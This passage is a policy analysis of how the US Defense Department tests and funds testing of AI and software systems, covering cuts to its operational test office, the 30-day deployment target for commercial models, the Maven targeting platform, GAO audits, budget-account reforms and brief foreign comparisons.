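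The office did not become noticeably more lenient. Of the 11 systems it could judge, it found 4 operationally effective, or 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show a trend, but an office under pressure to approve weapons would presumably have found a larger share effective. It also refused one test plan and one master plan because the programs had not provided enough resources to check their simulations.

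Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, had predicted that 30 people could not do everything the law requires, especially the annual report. The office still published the report in March 2026, but it came out about two months later than the previous year's and was more than 100 pages shorter.

### Duplication and delay

The Pentagon argues that the office duplicated work done by the services' own test agencies. In a statement quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department said the change would return the office to its role as an oversight body and show the services "greater trust". Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, partly agreed. He valued the office's work but called it burdensome, and said its scope had grown enough that "scaling it back might make some sense". GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

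Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office and a strong critic of the cuts, acknowledged that it performed many unstated functions. His example was outreach on new testing technology, which he said the services lacked the staff to do themselves. Non-statutory work is therefore not necessarily redundant, and for AI this kind of work may be among the most useful the office does.

Former officials who spoke to Defense One for *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer, but that safety might not, since the services would keep testing. But William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under Biden, doubted that the Air Force's test centre had enough influence to get problems fixed on its own. The August 2026 letter also refers to the services reducing their own test capabilities, which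 would weaken the argument for relying on them.

There is little evidence that the test office's reviews delayed weapon programs. Extra reviews take time, but GAO had already traced most program delays to unrealistic plans. According to Warren and Norcross, the department has not given Congress the internal review behind the memorandum or any analysis of the savings, so outsiders cannot check the claims about delays or savings.

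The motive for the cuts is also in dispute. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defence system had helped to trigger the cuts. The department later said that the office would work with others to decide how much oversight Golden Dome needed. Anonymous claims about motive are weak evidence, and the case for or against a smaller office does not depend on them.

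### The former directors' argument and GAO's warning

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the office's two most recent Senate-confirmed directors before the cuts, make the fullest argument against them in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They support faster purchasing, continuous testing and more automation, but object to dismissing testers before the automated tools are ready. Few of these tools have yet been proven in realistic operational tests, so the department may end up "with neither people nor technology" to evaluate AI-enabled systems.

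They also argue that less testing can slow adoption. Commanders who do not know a system's limits may refuse to use it or trust it too much. The risk is greater with AI because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence and can change as its data change.

Schmidt and Guertin were defending an office they had run, and they offered no measurements of lost trust or slower adoption. Their argument about timing is still persuasive, because if automated tests will eventually replace some human work, the department needs experienced testers to check the tools before it relies on them.

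Most criticism in Congress came from Democrats. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said more cautiously that he had questions about a step that would reverse congressional policy.

Critics often cite GAO's warning that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. GAO's summary attributes this warning to the action officers, who are well placed to see the problem but also have an interest in getting more staff. GAO established from records that the office had lost posts and that its oversight list had shrunk, and it judged that the reductions limited the depth and breadth of oversight. Defense News pointed out that the audit identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a system reaching troops with an undetected fault.

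It would be hard to find a case this soon in which the cuts let a faulty weapon through. A weapon removed from the test office's oversight list in 2025 may not see combat for years, and if it wasn't tested thoroughly, there is no record of its faults.

### The November 2025 overhaul and the response in Congress

In November 2025 Hegseth extended the emphasis on speed to the whole acquisition system. He announced that "portfolio acquisition executives", each responsible for a group of related programs, would replace program executives. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. The reasoning is that troops face more danger from waiting for a weapon than from receiving an imperfect one. That is plausible for a simple drone in an urgent conflict, but fielding an untested AI system can also increase operational risk.

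DOT&E quotes a passage from the strategy behind the overhaul that calls for integrated testing that avoids redundancies. In practice, this means less separate testing. The office intends to use more data from contractors' own tests and wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Sharing data should save time and reveal faults earlier, but it also makes the office more dependent on evidence from people with an interest in the result, when it has fewer analysts to check that evidence.

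Congress has resisted the cuts but has not reversed them. Section 904 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and for support from research centres such as IDA. The department's next budget request for the office was about a third of its fiscal 2026 funding. Congress also told the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. The office missed that deadline and still had not submitted the report in May 2026. In June it was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

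By July 31, 2026, the department had removed all of the office's annual reports from its website. According to POGO, the department called this a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. POGO found in mid-August that the files were still on the site but that nothing linked to them, and it then published the links. Warren and Norcross argued that the reports were unclassified and that Congress had always meant the public to see them. The provision they cite requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version but does not mention a website.

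## Who tests commercial AI models before the military uses them?

A commercial AI model can reach military users without an independent test of how well it performs military tasks. The Department of Defense checks the security of the model and the network that hosts it, but the laws on operational testing rarely apply to these models. The department also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test anything besides security.

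The vehicle-recognition module in the worked example has one job, so a tester knows what to measure. But one office may use a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to fill in travel forms while another uses it to compare battle plans, and good results on the forms are almost no evidence of how well it compares battle plans.

Agencies often buy commercial AI models as a service, so the company can change a model after testing. Most of the contracts and agreements covered in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) were for services.

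### The 30-day target

Hegseth set the target in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a delivery schedule with AI companies so that their latest models could be in use within 30 days of public release. He also made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

The order gives companies that deliver at once an advantage over those that want to wait for an outside evaluation, though it does not require every unit to switch models on day 30. It lists no tests that must be complete by then. The only new benchmark Hegseth ordered was for "model objectivity", meaning that a model should answer truthfully and without ideological tuning.

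If a company releases a new model on March 1, 2027, troops could be using it by March 31 under the target. The Army's vehicle-recognition module, which succeeds in its field trial in April 2027, has to wait until March 2029 for operational test funding.

So far the department has been much slower than this when adding a new supplier. In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. Google's Gemini came first, and officials said that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. Those two went live on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Testing may not explain the wait of almost nine months, because contracts and security approvals take time too. A fairer check on the target would be how soon users get a new version from a supplier already on the platform.

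All three products have clearance at Impact Level 5, the highest level for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance covers how safely a system stores and processes data, not how accurately the model interprets it. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, before it added ChatGPT and Grok (Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

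### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth's strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, security approval, contracting and hiring. To remove them, the under secretary for research and engineering must run a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

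The table applies the board's legal limit to the main checks that a commercial model might face.

| Check | What it covers | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Security of a system and its network | The department's own procedures, but not federal security law |
| AI testing manual | How to test whether an AI system works | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Tests and senior reviews of autonomous weapons | Possibly, since it is policy; the deputy secretary can already waive the reviews |
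| Initial operational test | Major weapon programs | No, but a commercial model is seldom one |
| Assessment under the fiscal 2026 defence act | Major AI systems already in use | No, but the deadline is January 2028 |

Security approval is therefore the firmest requirement. Congress, too, wants it to go faster and has ordered mandatory timelines for the officials who approve cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The requirement to test whether a commercial model does its job well comes mostly from department policy, which the board can waive. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

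### Paying by subscription

An office can usually pay for a commercial model from its operation and maintenance account, as it would for other software with an annual fee. The purchase then skips the budget activities for prototypes and system development, where programs normally plan their tests. It also means no one has to file the cost sheet that would show Congress what the department spent on testing the model.

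An office that planned only to buy a subscription may have no research money for a formal operational test, so it has a practical reason not to ask for one.

In July 2025 the department signed its best-known deals, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. It used the flexible authority that the Defense Innovation Unit uses for prototypes, which lets the department and each company negotiate the testing terms. Hegseth's strategy also draws on the 2025 budget law and a reserve of withheld funds, but it sets aside no amount for testing.

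### What the June 2026 memorandum says about assurance

President Trump signed a broader order on June 5, 2026, covering the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes "assurance" one of four pillars of policy. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test it for security and function.

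The order also tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help testers a lot by giving them a fixed version to test and a chance to test its replacement before the company switches over. The requirement fits poorly with the 30-day target, though, because serious testing before each approval takes time.

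Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that NSPM-11 neither identifies an office responsible for assurance nor directs any money to it. They are right about the money, since the order mentions an AI test range only as part of a plan for computing facilities and "subject to the availability of appropriations".

NSPM-11 puts no single office in charge of assurance, but it assigns some of the work. The Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. They also had to help write a joint strategy for managing AI risks. NSPM-11 does not require whoever runs the tests to be independent of the office buying the model.

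Two former officials read the order more favourably in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the order brings testing in-house. The Biden administration had relied on voluntary tests through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

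In-house testers can work with classified missions and data that most outsiders never see, but they work for the agencies that want to use the models quickly.

### The testing capacity of the Chief Digital and AI Office

The office that has to deliver new models within 30 days also leads much of the department's work on testing them. Officials told GAO that its Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division was also supposed to reduce regulatory barriers. Oliverio reported that seven of its ten posts were vacant. This suggests that the immediate shortage was of people, although the department might have filled more posts if testing had been a higher priority.

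The office has some tools, including the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of software for checking AI models. In 2024 the office hired Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, to develop a way of testing large language models for military use. Scale AI is independent of the military offices that buy models, but it has a commercial interest in the market it was helping to test because it has sold data to model makers and AI software to the department.

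In August 2025 the department had the Chief Digital and AI Office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The under secretary is now responsible for deploying commercial models, waiving test rules, overseeing developmental testing and supervising the Test Resource Management Center. A team that wants to release a model and a team that wants a month to test it therefore answer to the same official.

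Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting principal deputy, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said it had freed his staff from running a separate business office and let them concentrate on delivering AI. That may well be true, but he did not describe any benefit to testing.

The strategy's performance measures also favour delivery. The office must rank AI projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. A tester who finds a serious fault slows the project, and none of the strategy's measures give credit for the discovery.

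The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The new name does not change its legal duties. But by late November its website listed only two leaders, and officials would not describe its other senior posts, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

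### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

The most prominent reported use of a commercial model in combat was during the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to press reports that Kane and Chaudhry cite. It accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a command platform built by the software company Palantir. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days, according to Pentagon data.

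These figures measure the pace of the campaign, but not how many of the suggested targets were correct, how many the officers rejected, or how many they would have found without the software.

Much less is known about the testing. GAO's April review covered the part of Maven that belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Officials there said the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. As a result, they could not hold suppliers accountable for their weekly deliveries. They later gave several companies small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments, and they were adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

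The buyer ran those trials to choose among suppliers, and GAO describes this part of Maven as image analysis, so the trials don't show how well Claude ranks targets inside Palantir's platform. There seems to be no public record of an independent operational test of Claude in that platform, though a classified one may exist.

The department was in a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. A federal judge called those actions "illegal and baseless" in August, but the dispute was still unresolved in October. In May the department had signed agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan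 Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

If the department replaces Claude with one of their models, any earlier test of Claude in Maven will be out of date. Two models can answer the same question differently even if the officer sees the same interface.

Pentagon leaders have ordered that the Maven Smart System become a formal program of record. This could make testing easier to trace, because such a program normally has its own budget and a manager responsible for its test plan. But in November, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven.

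### GAO's review of 13 AI purchases

GAO examined 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. Four of the purchases were in defence: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for the Army's new XM-30 combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure. GAO did not choose the 13 purchases to be representative, so they are useful mainly as examples.

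Officials at every agency interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. NIST officials said that well-defined, universal tests do not exist yet because AI services vary so much.

Repeated testing is still possible. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, has been running the same tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. The tests cover chat and office support, so the military could copy the routine but would need its own questions.

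A rushed purchase can also rule out testing later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract for a planning tool because a new one would have made it miss its deadlines. It then found that the contract did not let it require further testing from the supplier. The 30-day target could easily cause the same problem for military buyers unless they write testing terms into their agreements before a model is released.

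Project Linchpin has a contract specifically for test and evaluation services, which several AI projects can use. Military buyers rarely pay for testing this way.

Testing an AI system can cost far less than licensing it. Army officials rejected proposals to license AI for the XM-30 at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The $6 million test in the worked example would cost about 1 percent of that annual total.

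### The model assessment team and the House framework

Congress has ordered a more systematic approach, but it will not have its full effect until 2028. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), creates a team, led by the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, to write a common framework for assessing AI models.

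| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth sets the 30-day target |
| June 1, 2026 | Deadline to set up the assessment team |
| October 3, 2026 | Deadline for standard test methods under NSPM-11 |
| June 1, 2027 | Deadline for the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline to assess all major AI systems |

The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures and security, with closer assessment for riskier uses. The department may accept assessments by other agencies, which could avoid repeating work. But section 1533 provides no money, and the law does not put the operational test office on the team, although the Secretary can add it.

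A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and be part of, or affect, an information system whose failure would do serious harm. The definition excludes anything still in research or testing that the department has not deployed, so the assessments due by 2028 will cover systems that people already use. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating future models. These could lead to tests before deployment, but Congress did not require models to pass them.

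Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would write the 30-day goal into law for shared platforms such as GenAI.mil. The department would have to develop the means to attack models to find security weaknesses, and to check the models' suppliers. It would also keep a registry of each model's versions and performance, which could help testers see which version had passed and what had changed since.

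The section does not specify an independent tester or any funding. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

The section on incident reporting might give testers more power. If an AI failure needed a department-wide response, someone would have to confirm that the fix was in place before use of the system could continue. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a separate bill that would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to report serious security incidents within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. This would give the department more of the data that testers need, but the companies would still be reporting on themselves.

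### Is it riskier to wait or to deploy?

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve quickly, so a force that tests a model for a year may end up with one much worse than its enemy's. A newer model may also make fewer mistakes, so delaying its use can itself cause harm. Users in the field can also find faults that testers did not think to look for, but this helps only if developers act on their reports within days.

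Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of old barriers necessary and long overdue, but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. It raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in test facilities, staff or legal support. They write that it also missed its own July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has made no statement about the projects' status. One of those projects, GenAI.mil, was already in wide use by then, so this criticism applies better to the others.

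Like Schmidt and Guertin, they argue that skipping tests can slow adoption. The number of GenAI.mil users suggests that this has not happened with office work. In combat, users may be more likely to trust a model too much than to avoid it. Exact coordinates and a ranked list of targets can make a model's output seem more certain than it is, and a tired officer may simply accept it. User feedback will not catch such errors if users do not notice them.

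Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark as evidence that AI models are unreliable. Leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of its short factual questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and performance on trivia is a poor guide to performance in targeting. The wide range does support their narrower point that reliability depends heavily on the model and the task.

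Thirty days is probably enough for travel forms and meeting notes, since mistakes there do little harm and people can usually correct them. Thirty days is much harder to justify for a model that ranks targets. In his strategy, Hegseth does not distinguish between these uses and asks for the latest models "across all echelons".

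## Would a single budget account for software help testing?

A single budget account would make it easier to pay for tests of new or updated software, but it would not require anyone to run them. The Pentagon has been trying the idea since 2021 in a small pilot, budget activity 6.8. There seems to be no public evidence on whether the pilot has changed how much or how its programs test.

A single budget account is appealing for commercial AI models because an office could use the same money to pay for its subscription and a formal operational test.

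### How the software pilot works

Defence officials call the budget accounts "colors of money". In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, argued that these colors "doom" software projects, because developers keep changing software for as long as people use it. The board wanted a new account that could cover software from first design to final upkeep.

Congress allowed a smaller pilot within the research account. By law, programs in the pilot can also spend the money on purchases and upkeep. The department's proposed legal wording also named testing as a permitted use, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *New DoD RDT&E Appropriation Budget Activity*. A manager can therefore use the same money to write software, test it, install it on ships and fix it later.

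Bianco and Hujber (2024) analysed the department's reports to Congress on the pilot in *Measure and Assess the Effectiveness of Navy and DoD Pilot BA-08 (Software)*, a graduate project at the Naval Postgraduate School. Eight programs began receiving pilot money in early 2021. The Senate's spending bill for that year had set aside $690.8 million for them, according to Inside Defense.

The department chose programs that already had full funding and a moderate to high chance of success. It also preferred programs that already released software in short cycles. Good results in this group would not show that an average program would do as well.

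### What the eight programs reported

The results below come from the reports that Bianco and Hujber analysed, except those for the two Navy programs, whose managers spoke to Federal News Network in 2023.

| Program | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Space Command and Control | Helps commanders protect satellites | Eight applications accepted for use in fiscal 2021, up from three |
| Defensive Cyber Operations | Defends Army networks | $1.1 million in costs avoided |
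| National Background Investigation Services | Automates background checks | Five times as many releases |
| Global Command and Control System–Joint | Shares intelligence and the status of forces | Productivity up 125 percent |
| Maritime Tactical Command and Control | Plans naval operations | On 15 ships within the year, with five new versions |
| Risk Management Information | Tracks Navy safety incidents | A release about every three weeks |
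| Acquisition Visibility | Tracks the cost and schedule of defence programs | A better year, but not because of any fundamental change from the pilot |
| Project Maven | AI for intelligence and surveillance | Expected to save years in moving to production |

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Four of the eight programs gave no comparison with a conventionally funded program. The space program changed in many other ways during the same period, so the Air Force could not say how much of the improvement came from the pilot. Most of the programs were also part of other reforms. Bianco and Hujber concluded that there was too little evidence to credit the pilot alone.

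Maven, the only program in the pilot that was mainly about AI, was also the only one that had relied on a single account before joining. That account held research money, which Maven could already use to pay for both development and tests. An Army network program outside the pilot also ran entirely on research money and reported no trouble with accounts. Both cases suggest that a program can get some of the benefit without a new budget activity, as long as it does not need to buy or maintain much.

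### Why appropriators resisted

The department asked to add five more programs for fiscal 2022, and Congress refused them all. The list included $186 million for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and nearly $1 billion for the Navy's main computer network, according to Serbu and Maucione's *Congress taps brakes on DoD project to reform IT funding*. The House Appropriations Committee had accepted all but the Navy network.

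The appropriations committees wanted proof that the pilot worked, so they asked for quarterly reports with performance measures and an assessment of similar programs under ordinary funding, according to Nextgov's *Funding for DOD's software pilots holds strong in 2022* (2022). A year later they complained that the reports were late and lacked "a baseline for analyzing the effectiveness" of the pilot. Senate appropriators would not support any expansion until the department provided better data.

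The defence department replied that it could not isolate the pilot's effect from that of other changes. The Navy said that two years was too short to prove the pilot's value with numbers, and that a larger group of programs would produce better statistics. Ellen Lord, who had championed the pilot as the Pentagon's acquisition chief, blamed poor communication, saying lawmakers were not getting the information they needed. Russell Rumbaugh, then the Navy's financial chief, called the two Navy programs a chance to "earn the trust" of Congress.

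Congress wanted better data before it would add programs, but the Navy wanted more programs so that it could produce that data. The Navy is right that eight programs are too few for good statistics. But the department could still have recorded the same basic measures for the pilot programs and the eight comparison programs from the start, and sent them on time. Federal News Network repeatedly asked the Navy for figures distinguishing its pilot programs from the others, and the Navy could not provide any.

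Congress has since let the pilot grow to $1.6 billion in fiscal 2026, more than double the amount in the Senate's 2021 bill. Its new line for enterprise platforms, for which the department requested $402.8 million, combines earlier work on department-wide data, according to HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities*. Older programs also remain in the pilot. HigherGov's *Acquisition Visibility* lists a $17.5 million request for that program in fiscal 2026.

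### What the budgeting commission recommended

The Commission on Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE) Reform (2024), which Congress created to review how the Pentagon plans and spends its budget, was more positive about the pilot. It concluded that the pilot had shown the value of lowering the barriers between accounts. The commission relied partly on interviews and case studies, which are better at showing that a problem exists than how much a particular reform would help.

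For example, the Air Force's accounting system, which the department had tried to add to the pilot, needed a software patch in fiscal 2023. Financial managers and lawyers spent considerable time deciding which parts of the patch were maintenance and which were upgrades that needed research money, though the developers saw no difference between the two. The Air Force then had to move money between accounts, which delayed the patch.

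The commission did not recommend simply enlarging the pilot. It worried that this would add one more category of money and a new barrier between software and hardware in the same program. It made three proposals instead:

- **Recommendation 11A** would let research, procurement, or operation and maintenance money pay for the full cycle of software work, including testing.
- **Recommendation 11B** would let operation and maintenance money pay for hardware improvements to systems already in service, even if they add new capability.
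- **Recommendation 11C** would fund each program and its office from one account, chosen by the program's main activity. An office that mostly buys aircraft would use aircraft procurement money for everything.

The commission saw 11A as an interim step towards a budget organised around military capabilities instead of stages of a product's life. It also proposed a special power to transfer money around the time of milestone decisions, according to a list by the Congressional Research Service (2024). That could help a prototype that has just succeeded but has no money for the next stage.

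The Department of Defense agreed to adopt the actions in the commission's 2023 interim report that it could take on its own. Its *Implementation Plan for the Recommendations from the Commission on PPBE Reform's Interim Report* (2024) called each one achievable, but warned that most might need more staff and money. There seems to be no public count of how many recommendations the department and Congress have carried out since.

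In May 2026, two years later, the House Armed Services Committee proposed ordering the department to carry out Recommendation 11A, so that work was apparently still unfinished.

### What House section 1511 would change

Section 1511 of the House Armed Services Committee's bill would require the department to rewrite its financial rules within a year. The new rules would let any of the three main accounts pay for software at every stage of its life. The committee lists testing as one of those stages, along with prototyping, fielding, upgrading and retirement. A program that needs new software could pay for it from whichever account it mainly relies on.

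The department would also have to send Congress a progress report every 90 days, with its latest draft or a detailed outline, until it issued the rules. This requirement suggests that the committee expected the department to move slowly.

In the worked example of the vehicle-recognition module, the drone's program office has procurement money that it cannot spend on a $6 million operational test. Section 1511 would probably lift that restriction. If Congress passed the section in December 2026 and the department met its deadline, the office could pay for the test in early 2028, about a year sooner than under the existing rules. It would still have to find the $6 million, perhaps by buying fewer drones.

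The new rules might not cover the whole test. The commission's version includes hardware tests that are "incidental" to software development, but this test needs $1.9 million for drones, targets and decoys, and a cautious lawyer might not consider all of that spending incidental.

The section also allows other laws to limit how a program spends its money. Appropriators write the annual spending law, so they could add restrictions even if the armed services committees didn't want any. Congress could still change or remove section 1511, like any other part of the bill, before passing the final act.

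### How much money can a portfolio executive move?

The portfolio acquisition executives whom Hegseth announced in November 2025 could give testing some of the same flexibility. In principle, they could move money from a delayed program in their group to one that is ready for a test.

Portfolio executives can move money between programs only within limits that Congress sets. Lawmakers approve money by budget line, and larger transfers between lines need their consent. An executive whose ten programs share one line therefore has much more freedom than one whose programs each have their own. The House bill tells the Defense Innovation Unit to work with portfolio executives, but its sections on that unit do not give the executives any new power to move money.

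Congress has sometimes agreed to merge budget lines. Special Operations Command reduced its research budget lines from 27 to 14 between 2010 and 2020, and the commission found that Congress still received the same information about them. The Army cut 93 research lines over five years after working out the changes with appropriators. Both organizations kept lawmakers involved from the start, which the software pilot did less well.

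Portfolio money could be particularly useful for shared test tools, such as the $8 million simulator in the worked example. An executive in charge of all four programs that needed the simulator could buy it. But the same executive could also use a healthy program's test money to cover another program's overspending.

### The case for flexible money

A single account would help most when a program manager wants to test but only has money set aside for other purposes, because the program would not have to wait for Congress to fund the test separately.

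A single account would also weaken a program's incentive to call a retrained model a minor release. If any of its money could pay for the retest, the program could describe the update honestly without losing its funding.

A single account could also let programs respond to test results more quickly. Christine Lamer, who manages the Navy's safety-incident system, told Federal News Network that her team had planned to spend 30 percent of its fiscal 2022 budget on development. When users' priorities changed, the team spent 67 percent on development without asking to move money between accounts. A program that found a serious fault in a test could likewise shift money to the repair and retest.

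The commission found that in ordinary programs, the work and risk of moving money discouraged many managers from asking to do it, so they reduced what the system would do or extended the schedule. Jane Rathbun, then the Navy's technology chief, said that people sometimes spent "six months with their lawyers" deciding which account to use. That leaves teams less time for testing.

Even with a single account, a program may have no money or have to wait out a continuing resolution. The Senate Appropriations Committee noted that in fiscal 2025 the US military spent an entire year under a continuing resolution for the first time. Congress has allowed the services to start some new work in these periods, with the Secretary's approval and a limit of $100 million a year, so a small AI program might get an exception.

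### What testing could lose

With a single account, testing would have to compete for money with everything else in a program's budget. Suppose the vehicle-recognition module had $20 million a year, including $3.6 million for four retests, and Congress cut the total by $2 million. The manager could cover $1.8 million of the cut by dropping two retests, without delaying any new feature.

The existing accounts do not protect test money very well either, because tests already compete with development for money in the research account. But a manager normally cannot spend research money on more finished drones or routine upkeep, and a single account would remove that limited protection. Lamer said that when her budget shrinks she can look for savings elsewhere, and "I don't have to wait for additional RDT&E, because it's colorless". A manager in another program might find those savings by cutting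 tests.

Congress could also see less of what programs spend on tests, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Money that can pay for an operational test of software | Separate test costs on the R-3 cost sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | Research | Yes, in budget activities 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7 |
| Software pilot | The program's pilot money | Not required |
| Section 1511 | The program's main account | Only if that is research money in 6.4, 6.5 or 6.7 |

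The commission argued that single accounts would help Congress see a program's full cost, which it now has to piece together from several budget books. That is probably true, but a committee that knows a program costs $20 million would not know whether $4 million or nothing was spent on testing. This is the easier problem to fix, because Congress could require pilot programs to report their test costs without splitting their money into separate accounts again.

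Independent testers might also lose some influence. The rules on which account to use include a requirement to consult the operational test office about small weapon updates. If the choice of account no longer mattered, the department might drop the consultation along with those rules, and section 1511 does not require the department to keep it.

The separate accounts also slow fielding, which sometimes gives testers time. Captain David Gast, who managed the Navy's maritime planning tool, said that his developers could probably have written software just as quickly under the old rules. Installing it widely would have been much harder, because that takes procurement or maintenance money. Nobody designed this delay as a safety check, and it holds back good updates as well as bad ones. But if the delay disappears, a program needs another point where a failed test can stop a release.

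The choice of account also affects how long a program has to commit its money. Pilot programs have two years, as in the research account, but under section 1511 a program that relied mainly on operation and maintenance money would have only one. If a supplier delivered a new model in late September, one-year money for testing it could expire before anyone signed a contract. The Commission on PPBE Reform asked Congress to let the services carry up to 5 percent of operation and maintenance money into the next year, which would help with small tests.

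Whether lawmakers accept these risks depends partly on how far they trust the Pentagon, and that trust has been strained in 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between the department and Congress. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that lawmakers supported some of the administration's spending aims but objected to how the Pentagon wanted to spend the money.

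### Did the pilot programs test differently?

The pilot's published results do not show whether a single budget account helps testing, because the department did not ask about it. Its template for collecting data from the eight programs covered 28 topics, including contracts, budget reviews and the time between releases, but none was about how a program tested its software, who ran the tests or what the tests cost.

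The nearest measure was the "change fail percentage", which normally means the share of updates that cause a failure in use. It could show that a program was releasing careless updates. But it counts only failures that somebody notices, and a recognition model that misses one vehicle in five may appear to work normally. A low figure would also be weak evidence that anyone independent had checked the software.

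Officials also asked how a single account had affected people in different jobs, such as program managers, contracting staff and engineers. Bianco and Hujber do not list testers among these jobs.

The increase in releases is ambiguous for the same reason. A program that issues five times as many versions may be testing each one with good automated tools, or testing each one less. The Navy planning tool had five new versions in 2023, but that count doesn't show how many were independently tested.

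GAO or the operational test office could still find out fairly easily whether a single account helps testing. The department has already named eight comparison programs, so either office could count the software releases in both groups and check how many had an independent test before fielding. The result would be rough with only 16 programs, and the pilot group would include programs that the department had expected to do well.

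## How do other countries and alliances organise and pay for testing?

The United Kingdom, NATO and the European Union all put public money into testing. The British government pays a company to run its test ranges, NATO gives start-ups small grants for test fees, and the EU shares the cost of tests with national governments. But no public document shows an independent tester there with both its own budget for testing a particular AI product and the power to hold that product back. Official rules and an audit make the British and NATO arrangements fairly easy to follow. The evidence on India, Ukraine and China comes mostly from official announcements, which cover plans in more detail than results.

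### Who must assure British defence AI?

British rules for defence AI depend on risk, not cost. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers recognition software, planning tools and language models used in personnel work. It excludes search engines and low-risk office tools. The vehicle-recognition module from the worked example costs far too little to trigger the American law on operational testing, but JSP 936 would cover it from the start.

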